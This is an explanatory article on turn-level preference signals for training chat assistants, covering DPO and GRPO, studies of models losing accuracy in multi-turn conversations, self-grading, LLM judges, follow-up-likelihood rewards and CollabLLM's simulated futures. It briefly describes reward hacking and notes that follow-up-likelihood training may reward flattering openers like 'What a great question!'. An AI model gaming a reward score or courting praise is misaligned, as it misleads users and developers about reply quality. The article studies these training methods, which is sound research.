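# Turn-Level Preference Signals in Long Conversations: Self-Feedback and Simulated User Reactions

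## What is a turn-level preference signal, and why is it needed?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Learning to predict text does not by itself make a model a useful assistant. To make the model more useful, developers collect preference signals, which are judgements about which of its replies are better, and train it to write more of the better kind.

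Usually the judgement concerns one reply, as it looks when written. But conversations can run to dozens of messages, and a reply that looked good may turn out to have led the rest of the exchange in the wrong direction. Researchers have therefore begun to build turn-level preference signals, which are scores or comparisons that apply to one reply within a conversation and can account for what came after it. Here, a turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it, and the follow-up is the user's next message.

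Suppose someone asks an assistant for a short speech for Maria's party on Friday. The assistant writes a warm, funny birthday speech. The user replies that it is a retirement party, so the assistant writes a new draft full of jokes about golf and long mornings in bed. After the user explains that Maria is retiring because she is ill and asks the assistant to remove the jokes, the next draft is fine.

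A rater who read each reply with only the earlier messages in view would find little wrong. The birthday speech does what the user asked, and the golf draft and the last draft each correct the one error the user had just pointed out. All three could earn good marks even though the conversation made the user explain everything piecemeal. This happened because the assistant filled a gap in the request with a guess, then guessed again when the first guess was wrong. The evidence is in the user's follow-ups, which came after the replies being rated. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, an undated blog post, blames this way of rating for overeager assistants, because annotators who see single replies reward an immediate solution over a question that would have helped more later.

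### How preference training works

Developers usually start by fine-tuning a model on example answers so that it responds to requests. They then have the model write two replies to the same message or conversation and ask a person which is better. The two replies and the person's choice form a preference pair.

People cannot read every reply that a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for them. It takes in a conversation and a reply and puts out a number, r. Its training rests on an assumption about how these numbers relate to human choices:

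P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If replies A and B have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's reward is higher by 1, A's chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, A's chance is 95%. For every pair in which the person chose A, training adjusts the reward model to reduce −log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)). This changes the model very little when it already ranks A far above B, and a lot when it ranks B above A.

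The next step is to train the assistant model, which in this role is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply. The policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. Training aims to maximise the average reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that moves too far tends to produce text that scores well without being better, a failure known as reward hacking.

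Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. It uses an explicit formula for the best solution to the penalised objective just described. Let p(A) be the probability that the policy gives to reply A, and p0(A) the probability under the starting model. At the best solution, r(A) equals β log(p(A)/p0(A)) plus a term that depends only on the conversation so far. That term cancels when two replies to the same conversation are compared, so substituting the rest into the preference formula gives a loss that needs only preference pairs as data: −log sigmoid(β[log(p(A)/p0(A)) − log(p(B)/p0(B))]), where A is the preferred reply and B the rejected one. Minimising this loss makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. Since the loss depends only on the gap between them, both replies can become less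 probable, provided the rejected reply's probability falls by a larger factor.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, uses scores instead of pairs. The policy writes a group of replies to the same conversation, say four, and a scorer rates them 8, 6, 6 and 4. The scorer can be a reward model, an automatic test, or an LLM judge (a language model instructed to score or compare replies). GRPO subtracts the group's mean, 6, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, about 1.4. The results, +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, are called advantages, and they set the direction and size of the update for each reply. Older methods train an additional network to estimate the expected score, but GRPO uses the group's mean. If all four replies get the same score, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

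### Judging a reply inside its conversation

In these formulas, the conversation before the reply can be any length. Whether training discourages the premature birthday speech depends on what information the judge has when it compares that speech with another reply.

Turn-level methods mostly follow the same steps. They start with the history at turn t (everything up to and including the user's message) and the reply the assistant actually gave. A model writes one or more alternative replies to the same history. A judge then compares or scores the replies, and the policy is trained towards the better one, with DPO for pairwise comparisons or GRPO for scores. Keeping the history fixed means the judge compares the replies, not the difficulty of the conversation. In Maria's case, the history at turn 1 is the bare request, the actual reply is the birthday speech, and an alternative might be to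 ask what the occasion is. A judge that sees only the request may well choose the speech, but one that also sees the follow-up has a reason to choose the question.

One inexpensive source of judgement is self-feedback, in which the model compares or scores its own replies when prompted, with or without seeing the follow-up. Another is a prediction of how the user would react, or a user simulator, which is a model that writes the user's side of the conversation. Real users are a third source, and their messages can contain things no model could work out, such as Maria's illness, which only her friends know about. However, a real follow-up answers only one reply, so the log doesn't show how the user would have responded to the question the assistant never asked. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* gives this as the reason researchers keep using simulated users despite their flaws.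 A simulator can respond to any number of alternative replies, though not necessarily as a person would.

Judgements also vary in how much of the conversation they cover, and any of these sources can judge a short or a long stretch. Judging this reply alone takes the least effort but misses the wrong guess about the party. Judging the next few turns as well would catch it, because the correction comes right away. A judgement of the whole conversation (did the user end up with a usable speech, and after how much work?) is closest to what the user wants, but it gives one verdict for three replies, so someone has to decide how much each reply contributed. This problem is called credit assignment.

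### How much models lose when a task takes several messages

The best-known measurement of the weakness comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which gave models the same tasks as complete instructions and as fragments spread over several messages. It used about 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, covering Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, school maths, table captions and document summaries. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. The fragmented version had five messages, and the first asked only how long it would be before Jay was ready for the snowball fight. For most tasks, a small model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one fragment per turn, choosing which came next.

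Fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, took part in more than 200,000 of these simulated conversations. Every model scored lower on every task when the instruction arrived in pieces, and the average loss was 39% of the single-message score. On tool calls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8 to 36.3 out of 100. Rewording the instructions explains little of this loss, because models that received all the fragments as a list in one message kept 95.1% of their original score.

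Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times in each form, so they could check whether the models had lost the ability to do the tasks. They defined aptitude as the score at the 90th percentile of the runs, roughly what a model scores on a good run, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving good and bad runs of the same instruction about 50 points apart. The models could often still do the tasks, but the results depended heavily on how the conversation happened to go. The team identified causes like those in the story of Maria's speech: the models gave full answers before they had the facts, filled in missing details with assumptions, and based later replies on earlier wrong ones.

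Simple remedies recovered only part of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 when it received the full instruction at once and 59.1 when it received the instruction in fragments. Repeating all earlier fragments in every new user message raised the average to 65.3. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), the final version of the study, adds that warning the model in advance about incomplete, multi-turn requests gained about 1%.

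The set-up overstates the trouble real users have in one way, since few people reveal their requirements one small piece at a time. It understates the trouble in other ways, because the simulated user always supplies every fact in the end and never changes course, and the scoring credits the best answer a model gives at any point in the conversation. Laban and colleagues think their figures probably understate the trouble real users have, which is a reasonable guess, but the study included no real users.

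Later models have improved in places. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the six tasks on newer models and found a loss of 33%. The baseline seems to be the one-message list of fragments. Against that baseline, the original loss would have been about 36%, so the progress is smaller than it looks.

A re-test from September 2026 is even less encouraging. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reused 414 of the tasks with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 91.7% when all the information came in one message and 55.4% when it came over several turns. Some of the eight models are small, but with the four task types pooled, GPT-5.6 Luna still fell from 93% to 63% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 95% to 61%. Programming has become the exception, with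 GPT-5.6 Luna falling only from 96% to 93%. The study scores only the final reply, which is stricter than crediting the best attempt.

These results call for caution because five models of very unequal strength each solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks in the multi-turn form. That looks more like a shared habit or a quirk of the test than like five separate limits of ability. Brief training on similar conversations raised one of the five, Gemma 4 26B, from 42% to 64%, so the ceiling is not fixed.

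Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when the user says more than the task requires. Two harmless questions from the user about a requirement lowered scores by a further 4.4 points on average, and a change that the user proposed and then withdrew lowered them by 8.1. In one case, the user suggested raising a worker's pay from $0.80 to $0.90 per task and then rejected the idea, but GPT-5.6 Luna still used $0.90 in its calculation.

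The harm from late information alone is less settled. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, found that GPT 5.5's accuracy on school maths fell only from 99.0% to 96.0% when the user gave two details late. Accuracy was 80.5% when the conversation also included two revisions and two switches to a related task. Strong recent models may handle one or two late details but still lose accuracy when the user's goal changes.

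Some evidence suggests that training can repair much of the damage. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the losses to misread intentions rather than missing capability. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to behave in fragmented conversations as they do when given the complete instruction, which brought them to between 92% and 100% of their single-message performance. This suggests that the weakness is something models have learned or failed to learn, but none of these experiments tests whether rating replies one at a time caused it.

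The most direct evidence that individual replies matter comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took conversations in which a model had done worse when given an instruction in fragments than when given it in full, replaced one earlier reply with the single word "Acknowledged", and replayed the user's remaining messages. In 76 of 157 failed conversations (48%), at least one such replacement led to success. Each conversation had about six replies to try, so luck accounts for some of these reversals. A smaller check on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, an open model, also reran each conversation with the reply left in place. Compared with these reruns, 57 replacements improved the outcome, 35 made it worse and 127 changed nothing. Across the five models in the study, blanking every earlier reply helped considerably with tool calls but did harm in programming,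 where earlier drafts are often worth keeping.

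## How can a model score a reply by predicting the user's reaction?

The replays with a reply blanked out suggest that one early reply can spoil a whole conversation. To train a model to avoid such replies, developers need a way to tell them from better ones. Using the model itself as the judge takes the fewest resources.

### Models that grade their own replies

In self-grading, the model judges its own alternative replies without seeing the user's follow-up. This relies on the model recognising a good reply more reliably than it writes one.

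In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, grade its own replies and train on the results over repeated rounds. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to mark an answer. The model then wrote four replies to each new prompt and marked each out of 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Because the marks varied between attempts, they averaged three marks for each reply. They paired the replies with the highest and lowest averages as a preference pair and discarded ties. After DPO on about 4,000 such pairs, the improved model wrote and marked the replies for another round.

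With GPT-4 as the judge, the model beat GPT-4 Turbo on 9.9% of test prompts before any self-graded training, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. It also got better at grading, although the self-graded pairs included no examples of grading. On pairs of answers that people had ranked, its agreement with them rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. Its replies more than doubled in average length, and Yuan and colleagues warn that this may explain part of the gain in win rate, since judges tend to favour long answers.

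Length does not fully explain the gains. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) repeated the procedure in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* with the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct, choosing the shortest of the top-scoring replies as the preferred one. Over four rounds, replies stayed about the same length, while the length-adjusted win rate rose from 25.5% to 35.5%.

However, both teams trained only on single requests, and better opening replies do not guarantee better replies later in a conversation. In the second experiment, self-graded training typically lowered the score for the second answer by more than 0.2 points out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test in which each task has a follow-up question. It did not improve the score for the first answer.

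Wu and colleagues reduced that loss to at most 0.1 by training the model's judging as well. The model compared pairs of its own judgements and learned from the ones it preferred, which also raised the win rate to 39.4%. But its marks became too high, rising from an average of 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. Marks no longer help to choose between replies if nearly every reply gets top marks. When the model compared two judgements with different marks, it chose the one with the higher mark 63% of the time before training and 98% after one round.

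A simple version of self-grading, analysed in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), shows another limit. It rewards a reply with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so training makes replies that the model already favours even more probable. This helps when the model usually knows the right answer and sometimes strays from it. But in the example of Maria's party, a model inclined to write a birthday speech immediately would become more inclined to do so.

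### How well models judge replies late in a conversation

*AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM judges on pairs of replies that came after at least four user messages. The pairs came from three existing datasets that label one reply in each pair as better. GPT-4o was tested on every pair in both orders and was counted as correct only if it chose the reply labelled better both times, because LLM judges often favour whichever reply comes first.

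On the test portion of Anthropic's helpfulness data, GPT-4o with a plain instruction got 55.7% right. An answer counted as right only if it was correct in both orders, so guessing separately for each order would score 25%. The score is poor, though well above chance.

Long conversations are hard to judge partly because what users do changes from message to message. Linguists call each thing a user does in a message, such as asking, thanking or correcting, a dialogue act. In "Okay thanks. And what are some typical forms required?", the user gives positive feedback, thanks the assistant and asks a question. Across the datasets, users changed their combination of dialogue acts from one message to the next about 73% of the time.

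Ramnath and colleagues therefore wrote an instruction that has the judge label the dialogue acts in the conversation before choosing a reply. Another instruction has it compare the replies on conversational maxims, which are principles of cooperative talk that the philosopher Paul Grice set out, such as being truthful, relevant, clear and sufficiently informative. The team also combined the two, using the maxims only when the dialogue-act judge gave different answers for the two orders. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

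| Judge | Anthropic test set | WildFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain instruction | 55.7 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o, dialogue acts | 59.8 | 72.7 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o, maxims | 49.8 | 62.2 | 69.9 |
| Dialogue acts, then maxims | 62.6 | 76.9 | 79.1 |
| The same, then a judge that explains its choice | 64.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model | 68.7 | 84.1 | 77.7 |

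Dialogue acts help on two of the datasets and hurt on WildFeedback, while maxims alone do worse than the plain instruction on every dataset. The combinations score highest among the GPT-4o judges, partly because the scoring rule counts an undecided pair as an error, so settling one can only raise the score. On the Anthropic test set, adding the maxims settled 6.8% of the pairs, 2.8 percentage points correctly and 4.0 incorrectly, which is worse than random guessing. On WildFeedback, the maxims settled more pairs correctly (3.9 points) than incorrectly (2.1), so they did add information there.

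The labels limit how well any judge could perform. Ramnath and colleagues found many pairs in which the replies were nearly equivalent or equally plausible, but the datasets have no label for a tie.

Judges from 2026 differ greatly in accuracy. For *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write pairs of conversations about the same documents and plant one flaw in a single turn of one conversation. A judge received credit only if it correctly identified the better conversation, the flawed turn and which of seven types of flaw it contained. The team rated 21 judges on the Elo scale used in chess, where a gap of 400 points means ten times the odds of success. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1959 points and the small open model gpt-oss-20b came last with 762, so on any given pair, the odds of a fully correct answer were nearly a thousand times higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

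Weak judges also labelled too many flaws as evasion, overstating its share by up to 42 percentage points. The weakest identified a failure to ask for clarification about 15 percentage points less often than it occurred. Maria's birthday speech went wrong in this way, because the model answered an ambiguous request without asking what she wanted. Since most self-feedback experiments use small models, those models' judgements may be weakest on the habit that turn-level training most needs to correct.

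Tang and colleagues tried four revised prompts on Claude Opus 4.7, with changes such as hints about the flaw types and a request to reason step by step, but none made it as accurate as the older Opus 4.6. The ranking of the judges also changed noticeably when they scored each conversation from 1 to 10 instead of comparing two (the rank correlation was 0.81), so a model that supplies good pairs for DPO may be less suited to supplying scores for GRPO.

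As a judge, GPT-5.5 ranked second on conversations it had written and seventh on those written by Opus 4.7, while Opus 4.7 ranked third on its own conversations and eleventh on GPT-5.5's. Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, but one model wrote both conversations in each pair, so the judge could not have favoured its own text over another model's. More likely, a judge spots a flaw more easily when the conversation was written using its own idea of that flaw. If so, the result would offer little support for self-grading, where the model has to find mistakes it did not intend to make.

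### From a verdict to a predicted reaction

Language models estimate which words come next, so developers can also score a reply by measuring how probable a particular user follow-up is after it, without asking the model for a verdict. If "What are you trying to say?" is more probable after one reply than after another, the first reply is probably more confusing.

The model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment in the follow-up, given the conversation, the reply and the earlier part of the follow-up. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the follow-up's log-probability, which is negative and closer to zero when the follow-up is more probable. The model doesn't generate any text, so the calculation is quick and always gives the same result.

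Mehri and Eskenazi used this idea to grade chatbots in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020). Their method, FED, relied on DialoGPT, a model trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. For each of eighteen qualities, such as being interesting or relevant, they wrote up to four positive follow-ups ("Wow! Very interesting.") and one to four negative ones ("That's really boring."). A reply's score was the summed log-probability DialoGPT gave the positive follow-ups minus the sum for the negative ones.

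Mehri and Eskenazi compared these scores with people's ratings of 124 conversations, some between two people and others between a person and the chatbot Meena or Mitsuku. For overall quality, the best version of FED reached a correlation of 0.21 for single replies and 0.44 for whole conversations, where 1 means perfect agreement on the order and 0 means none. Its scores correlated more strongly with ratings of whether a reply was interesting (0.41) than with ratings of whether it was correct (0.13) or understandable (0.11). Mehri and Eskenazi attribute this to Reddit, where people often react to dull posts but seldom remark that a post was understandable.

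Judging replies separately can mislead, as the human ratings show. Raters gave Meena's individual replies an average of 4.19 out of 5, and replies written by people 3.85. But they rated people higher on whole conversations, at 4.60 against 4.11 for Meena.

*Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood* (De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues, 2022) simplified FED into a method called FULL. FED's calculation included the probability of the conversation itself, which made the score depend on the conversation's length and its resemblance to Reddit. FULL counts only the probability of the follow-up. It also replaces DialoGPT with BlenderBot, another conversational model, and uses just five complaints, including "Not really relevant here" and "You're really confusing". Complaints predicted human ratings better than praise did, with an average correlation of 0.39 against 0.24.

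On the same conversations, FULL reached 0.51 for replies and 0.69 for whole conversations, ahead of twelve other automatic methods. These results probably overstate how well FULL would do on new conversations, because the team had used these ones to choose the language model and the five complaints.

### Turning predicted reactions into training data

FED and FULL used predicted reactions only to measure quality. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) introduced Follow-up Likelihood as Reward (FLR), which uses them to build preference pairs for training. FLR divides helpfulness into understanding, engagingness and instruction-following, and has ten positive and ten negative follow-ups for each. For example, "That makes perfect sense!" counts in favour of understanding, and "You didn't follow my instructions" counts against instruction-following.

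For each category c, the score of a reply is

s(c) = mean log P(positive follow-up | history, reply) − mean log P(negative follow-up | history, reply),

where each mean covers the ten follow-ups in the category. The final score is the average over the three categories:

s = [s(understanding) + s(engagingness) + s(instruction-following)] / 3.

This equals the mean over all thirty positive follow-ups minus the mean over all thirty negative ones, because every category has the same number of follow-ups.

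Suppose the user has just explained that Maria's party is a retirement party. Reply A is a new speech about her retirement, and reply B still wishes her a happy birthday. The following numbers are invented:

| Reply | Mean for positive follow-ups | Mean for negative follow-ups | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −9.0 | −12.0 | 3.0 |
| B | −11.0 | −10.5 | −0.5 |

After A, a typical positive follow-up is about 20 times as probable as a typical negative one, since e³ is about 20. After B, the negative ones are somewhat more probable. A score of zero has no special meaning, because some phrases are rarer than others regardless of the reply. But every score uses the same sixty phrases, so differences between scores are still meaningful.

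To create training data, the policy writes k replies to the same history. If k is 4 and the other two replies score 1.2 and 0.4, A has the highest score and becomes the preferred reply, B has the lowest and becomes the rejected one, and the method discards the other two. Using the highest and lowest scores avoids pairs that differ only slightly. If those scores are equal, the method discards the pair. DPO then trains the policy on the remaining pairs. Since the policy can also calculate the follow-up probabilities, the procedure can run without human labels or a separate reward model.

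Ordinary assistant models are trained mostly to write the assistant's side of a conversation, so the FLR team also fine-tuned the scoring model to react as a user, by swapping the roles in its training examples. Each example opens with a message in the user's position that invites the model to ask a question or set a task. The original request then appears as the model's own message, and the assistant's reply as the message it receives. The model learns to write the next message, which is feedback on that reply.

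GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the training feedback by rewriting 100,000 written evaluations (about 10,000, according to one passage of the paper) from the UltraFeedback dataset in the first person. The trained model still scores replies with the sixty set phrases, but its probabilities should reflect a user's reaction more closely.

### What FLR achieved

The team first checked whether FLR agreed with existing judgements on eight benchmarks with pairs of replies and four with ratings. Using FLR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose the preferred reply in 66.4% of pairs, and its scores had an average correlation of 0.43 with the ratings. When the team instead scored each reply by the probability the model gave it, the reward in the stripped-down self-grading described above, the results were 56.3% and 0.11. The model's predictions of what a user will say therefore contain information that is missing from its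 own preference for a reply.

Fine-tuning with swapped roles raised the results to 71.0% on the pairs and 0.58 on the ratings. ArmoRM, a reward model trained on about a million labelled pairs, reached 76.3% and 0.50.

Subtracting the score for negative follow-ups from the score for positive ones was essential. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct before fine-tuning, positive follow-ups alone scored 54.7% on the pairs, and negative ones alone scored 57.5%. One likely reason is that some replies make any short, chatty follow-up more probable, whether praise or complaint, and subtraction removes this effect.

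A single complaint, "What are you trying to say?", which is one of the five phrases in FULL, reached 66.6% alone, slightly more than all sixty phrases together. The set of sixty matched ratings better, so the other phrases have some use, but many of them seem to add more noise than information when the task is to choose between two replies.

The team then used FLR to train policies. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers with those of a version of GPT-4 and corrects for length, the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 28.7% to 33.2%, or to 34.2% with the fine-tuned scorer. Qwen2-7B-Instruct fell slightly when trained on the original FLR, from 29.7% to 28.8%, but rose to 34.3% when the fine-tuned Llama model did the scoring. FLR saved most of the labelling effort, but Llama did considerably better when trained on pairs chosen by ArmoRM, reaching 41.4% against 35.2% for fine-tuned FLR on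 the same prompts.

The trained model also became wordier. GPT-4 rated Llama's answers on twelve aspects, and with the original FLR, the conciseness score fell from 3.69 to 3.23 out of 5 and the overall average from 3.76 to 3.72. When asked how US states got their names, the trained model began, "What a great question!" The untrained model had also started warmly, calling the topic fascinating, so this one example proves little. Still, a score that rewards replies likely to draw "I love how you explained that" could well encourage charm. Mehri and Eskenazi had already warned that a model could raise its FED score by inviting the right follow-ups, and they recommended the method for checking and tuning systems, not as a replacement for human evaluation.

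### Why this says little about long conversations

Nine of FLR's twelve benchmarks consist of single requests. The other three average 2.4, 3.0 and 2.1 turns per prompt, short compared with the conversations *AMULET* used. Results on these three are mixed. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 58.7% of the pairs right on Anthropic's helpfulness data but 74.6% on the MT-Bench pairs. The low figure may reflect the labels more than the method, because the best competing reward model reached only 63.1% on the Anthropic data (the team left out ArmoRM, which had trained on that data). None of these tests shows whether FLR becomes more or less accurate as a conversation grows.

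The set follow-ups are also unlike what people write. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which describes how to train models on real users' messages, notes that users typically leave without giving explicit feedback. When they do object, they usually say something specific. In Maria's case, the user explained that it was a retirement party instead of writing "You didn't follow my instructions". None of FLR's sixty phrases can express that explanation.

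The phrases need not resemble real user reactions, because FLR needs only a phrase whose probability changes with the quality of the reply. The benchmark results show that the probabilities change usefully. But a low score gives the policy no information about what was wrong, and two replies with quite different faults can receive the same score.

The choice of scoring model matters too. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average scores for 30 chatbots had a correlation of 0.90 with their ratings from real users on the Chatbot Arena website. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the correlation was 0.63 before fine-tuning with swapped roles and 0.89 after. Some assistant models evidently need further training to stand in well for a user.

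But the feedback used for that training does not sound much like a user either. In one example, the assistant gives JavaScript code for converting 31 to binary, and the code contains an undefined variable. The feedback is that the answer should explain the code and open with a conversational phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help with that!" A teacher marking an exercise might write this, but someone who needed the code would be more likely to ask about the undefined variable.

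A more realistic prediction of the user would still leave out some things the real user knows, such as that Maria is retiring. At best, the scoring model could learn that people who make vague requests often supply the missing details later, and so score replies that ask for those details higher.

### Predicting the follow-up in words

In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to write out the follow-up it expects from the user instead of relying on set phrases. At each turn, the assistant can ask a question, work on an answer, or submit the last answer it showed. If it works on an answer, it writes a draft and predicts the user's follow-up, which a separate classifier labels as satisfied or unsatisfied. If the label is unsatisfied, the assistant revises the draft and predicts again, up to a fixed number of revisions, before showing the user the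 result.

The team trained the assistant, Qwen3-8B, to predict how a user would respond to each of its drafts, including the ones it discarded. They simulated the user with the open model Qwen3-32B, which had information about the task that the assistant lacked. The training targets were the simulated user's actual follow-up to the draft it saw and its reactions to the discarded drafts, which the team collected after the conversation. Training raised the probability that the assistant assigned to these responses when predicting.

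At the same time, GRPO compared whole conversations by how well the assistant did the task, minus a small penalty for the user's effort. The prediction training was capped at half the strength of the GRPO update so that learning to predict would not crowd out learning to do the task. Unlike in FLR, the predicted reaction is not part of the reward and helps only by giving the assistant a reason to revise its reply.

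The full method reached 79.6% accuracy on competition maths problems, against 74.1% for an assistant trained with GRPO alone. Zeng and colleagues removed the prediction training to see how much it contributed, keeping the reward and drafting procedure unchanged. The full method needed 8% fewer user messages in programming and 17% fewer in writing than the version without prediction training, and it did the tasks better.

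Letting the assistant ask a question addresses the difficulty with Maria's speech. When only the user has the missing fact, a predicted follow-up is a guess, and revising the reply to fit it can replace one wrong assumption with another. But simply encouraging the assistant to ask more questions lowered its scores in maths, programming and writing, so it has to learn when a question is worth the user's time.

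The savings count only messages that the user sees, not the hidden drafts and predictions, which take computing time and may keep the user waiting. Qwen3-32B simulated the user in training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from learning how that model responds.

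## How can simulated continuations show what a reply leads to?

A predicted follow-up covers only one message, so it cannot show what a reply leads to several turns later. The log of a real conversation covers the later turns, but only for the reply the assistant actually gave. Suppose a developer wants to know what would have happened if the assistant had asked about the occasion instead of writing Maria's birthday speech. In the next recorded message, the user mentions a retirement party, which happens to answer the question. In the message after that, the user asks the assistant to remove the jokes, but the assistant may not have written any in the alternative conversation, so the log is no use from that point on.

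Comparing two replies requires a continuation of each, but the log contains only the continuation of the reply that was sent. This counterfactual problem also affects the experiment in which Li and colleagues replaced a reply with "Acknowledged". As they point out, replaying the recorded messages misses how users might have adapted. A real user who got "Acknowledged" instead of a draft would probably have asked where the draft was.

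Developers therefore generate a new continuation. After the alternative reply, a user simulator writes the follow-up, the policy answers it, and the two alternate until the conversation ends or reaches a limit. A conversation generated this way is called a rollout. Most of the methods below use a role-playing simulator, an ordinary assistant model prompted to act as a user.

The simulator needs some information about the user, and the source of that information affects how reliable the simulation is. Suppose the user in a recorded conversation ended up frustrated, and developers tell the simulator to play a user who ends up frustrated. The old assistant may have caused the frustration, so the label describes that assistant as well as the user. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) proves that simulators steered by such whole-conversation labels become unreliable with a new assistant, and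 that the error compounds from turn to turn. Developers can avoid this problem by giving the simulator a goal that the user had before the first message.

### CollabLLM: scoring a reply by its simulated futures

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an assistant on simulated continuations of this kind. Each training conversation has a goal g, such as an article the user wants to end up with. The simulator sees the goal and the assistant does not. The score of a reply m after the history h is

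MR(m | h, g) = average of R(h + m + future | g) over the possible futures.

Wu and colleagues call this the multiturn-aware reward. R is a score for a whole conversation and has three parts:

R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity.

The method measures task success by extracting the final answer from the conversation and comparing it with a reference solution or running tests on it. The middle term subtracts a penalty for the tokens (words or word fragments) that the user has to read and write. The penalty per token, λ, is 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and maths, so 1,000 tokens reduce the score by 0.1 or 0.5 points. The total penalty never exceeds 1. An LLM judge gives the interactivity score, from 0 to 1, for how well the assistant engages with the user.

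The method can't average over every possible continuation, so it samples three and stops each after at most w further turns. Wu and colleagues set w to 2.

The following invented numbers show the effect for Maria's speech:

| Reply | Score if judged now | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Average of futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a birthday speech | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Asks what the occasion is | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

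The simulated user has the same information in all three futures, that Maria is retiring because she is ill, but the futures differ because the simulator generates text partly at random. After the birthday speech, the simulated user might explain everything at once, correct one point at a time, or give up. A judge that scores only the reply rates the speech 0.5 points above the question, while the average score over the futures is 0.3 points higher for the question.

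Three futures are a small sample. The best future after the speech scores as high as the worst after the question, so a comparison based on one future each could have ended in a tie. With noisier scores, it could have ranked the speech above the question.

To collect preference pairs, the method has a model write several replies at each turn. It then pairs the best with the worst, much as FLR does, but ranks them by multiturn-aware reward. The conversation continues from the preferred reply with the first follow-up from one of that reply's simulated futures, and the process repeats at the next turn.

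Wu and colleagues first built 500 such conversations for each of three tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant and GPT-4o-mini as the user. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on these conversations, either to imitate the preferred replies or with DPO. In a further online stage, Llama itself wrote the replies and took part in the simulations, so the rewards reflected what it would do next. This stage used either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

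This method of generating pairs can be used with other rewards. *Ask to Be Sure* (2026) adapts it to film recommendation, with Claude Sonnet 4 playing the user, and relabels the same pairs using a reward for reducing uncertainty.

### How CollabLLM did with simulated users

In the document task, the simulated user wanted something like one of 100 articles from the website Medium, and the score was BLEU, which measures the overlap in wording with that article. The other tasks were programming problems, scored by the share of solutions that passed the tests, and 200 hard competition maths problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged interactivity. Wu and colleagues compared the trained versions with the original model and with the same model prompted to ask questions and be proactive. In the table, each cell gives the task score, the thousands of tokens the assistant wrote per conversation, and interactivity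 out of 100:

| Model | Documents | Programming | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.2 / 2.49 / 46 | 9.3 / 1.59 / 22 | 11.0 / 3.40 / 44 |
| The same, prompted to be proactive | 35.0 / 2.18 / 62 | 11.0 / 1.51 / 34 | 12.5 / 2.90 / 46 |
| Imitation of preferred replies | 35.2 / 2.21 / 68 | 11.7 / 1.35 / 42 | 13.5 / 2.88 / 58 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 / 2.15 / 82 | 12.3 / 1.35 / 47 | 15.5 / 2.40 / 50 |
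| Online PPO | 38.5 / 2.00 / 78 | 14.0 / 1.35 / 41 | 13.0 / 2.59 / 52 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 / 2.00 / 92 | 13.0 / 1.31 / 52 | 16.5 / 2.37 / 60 |

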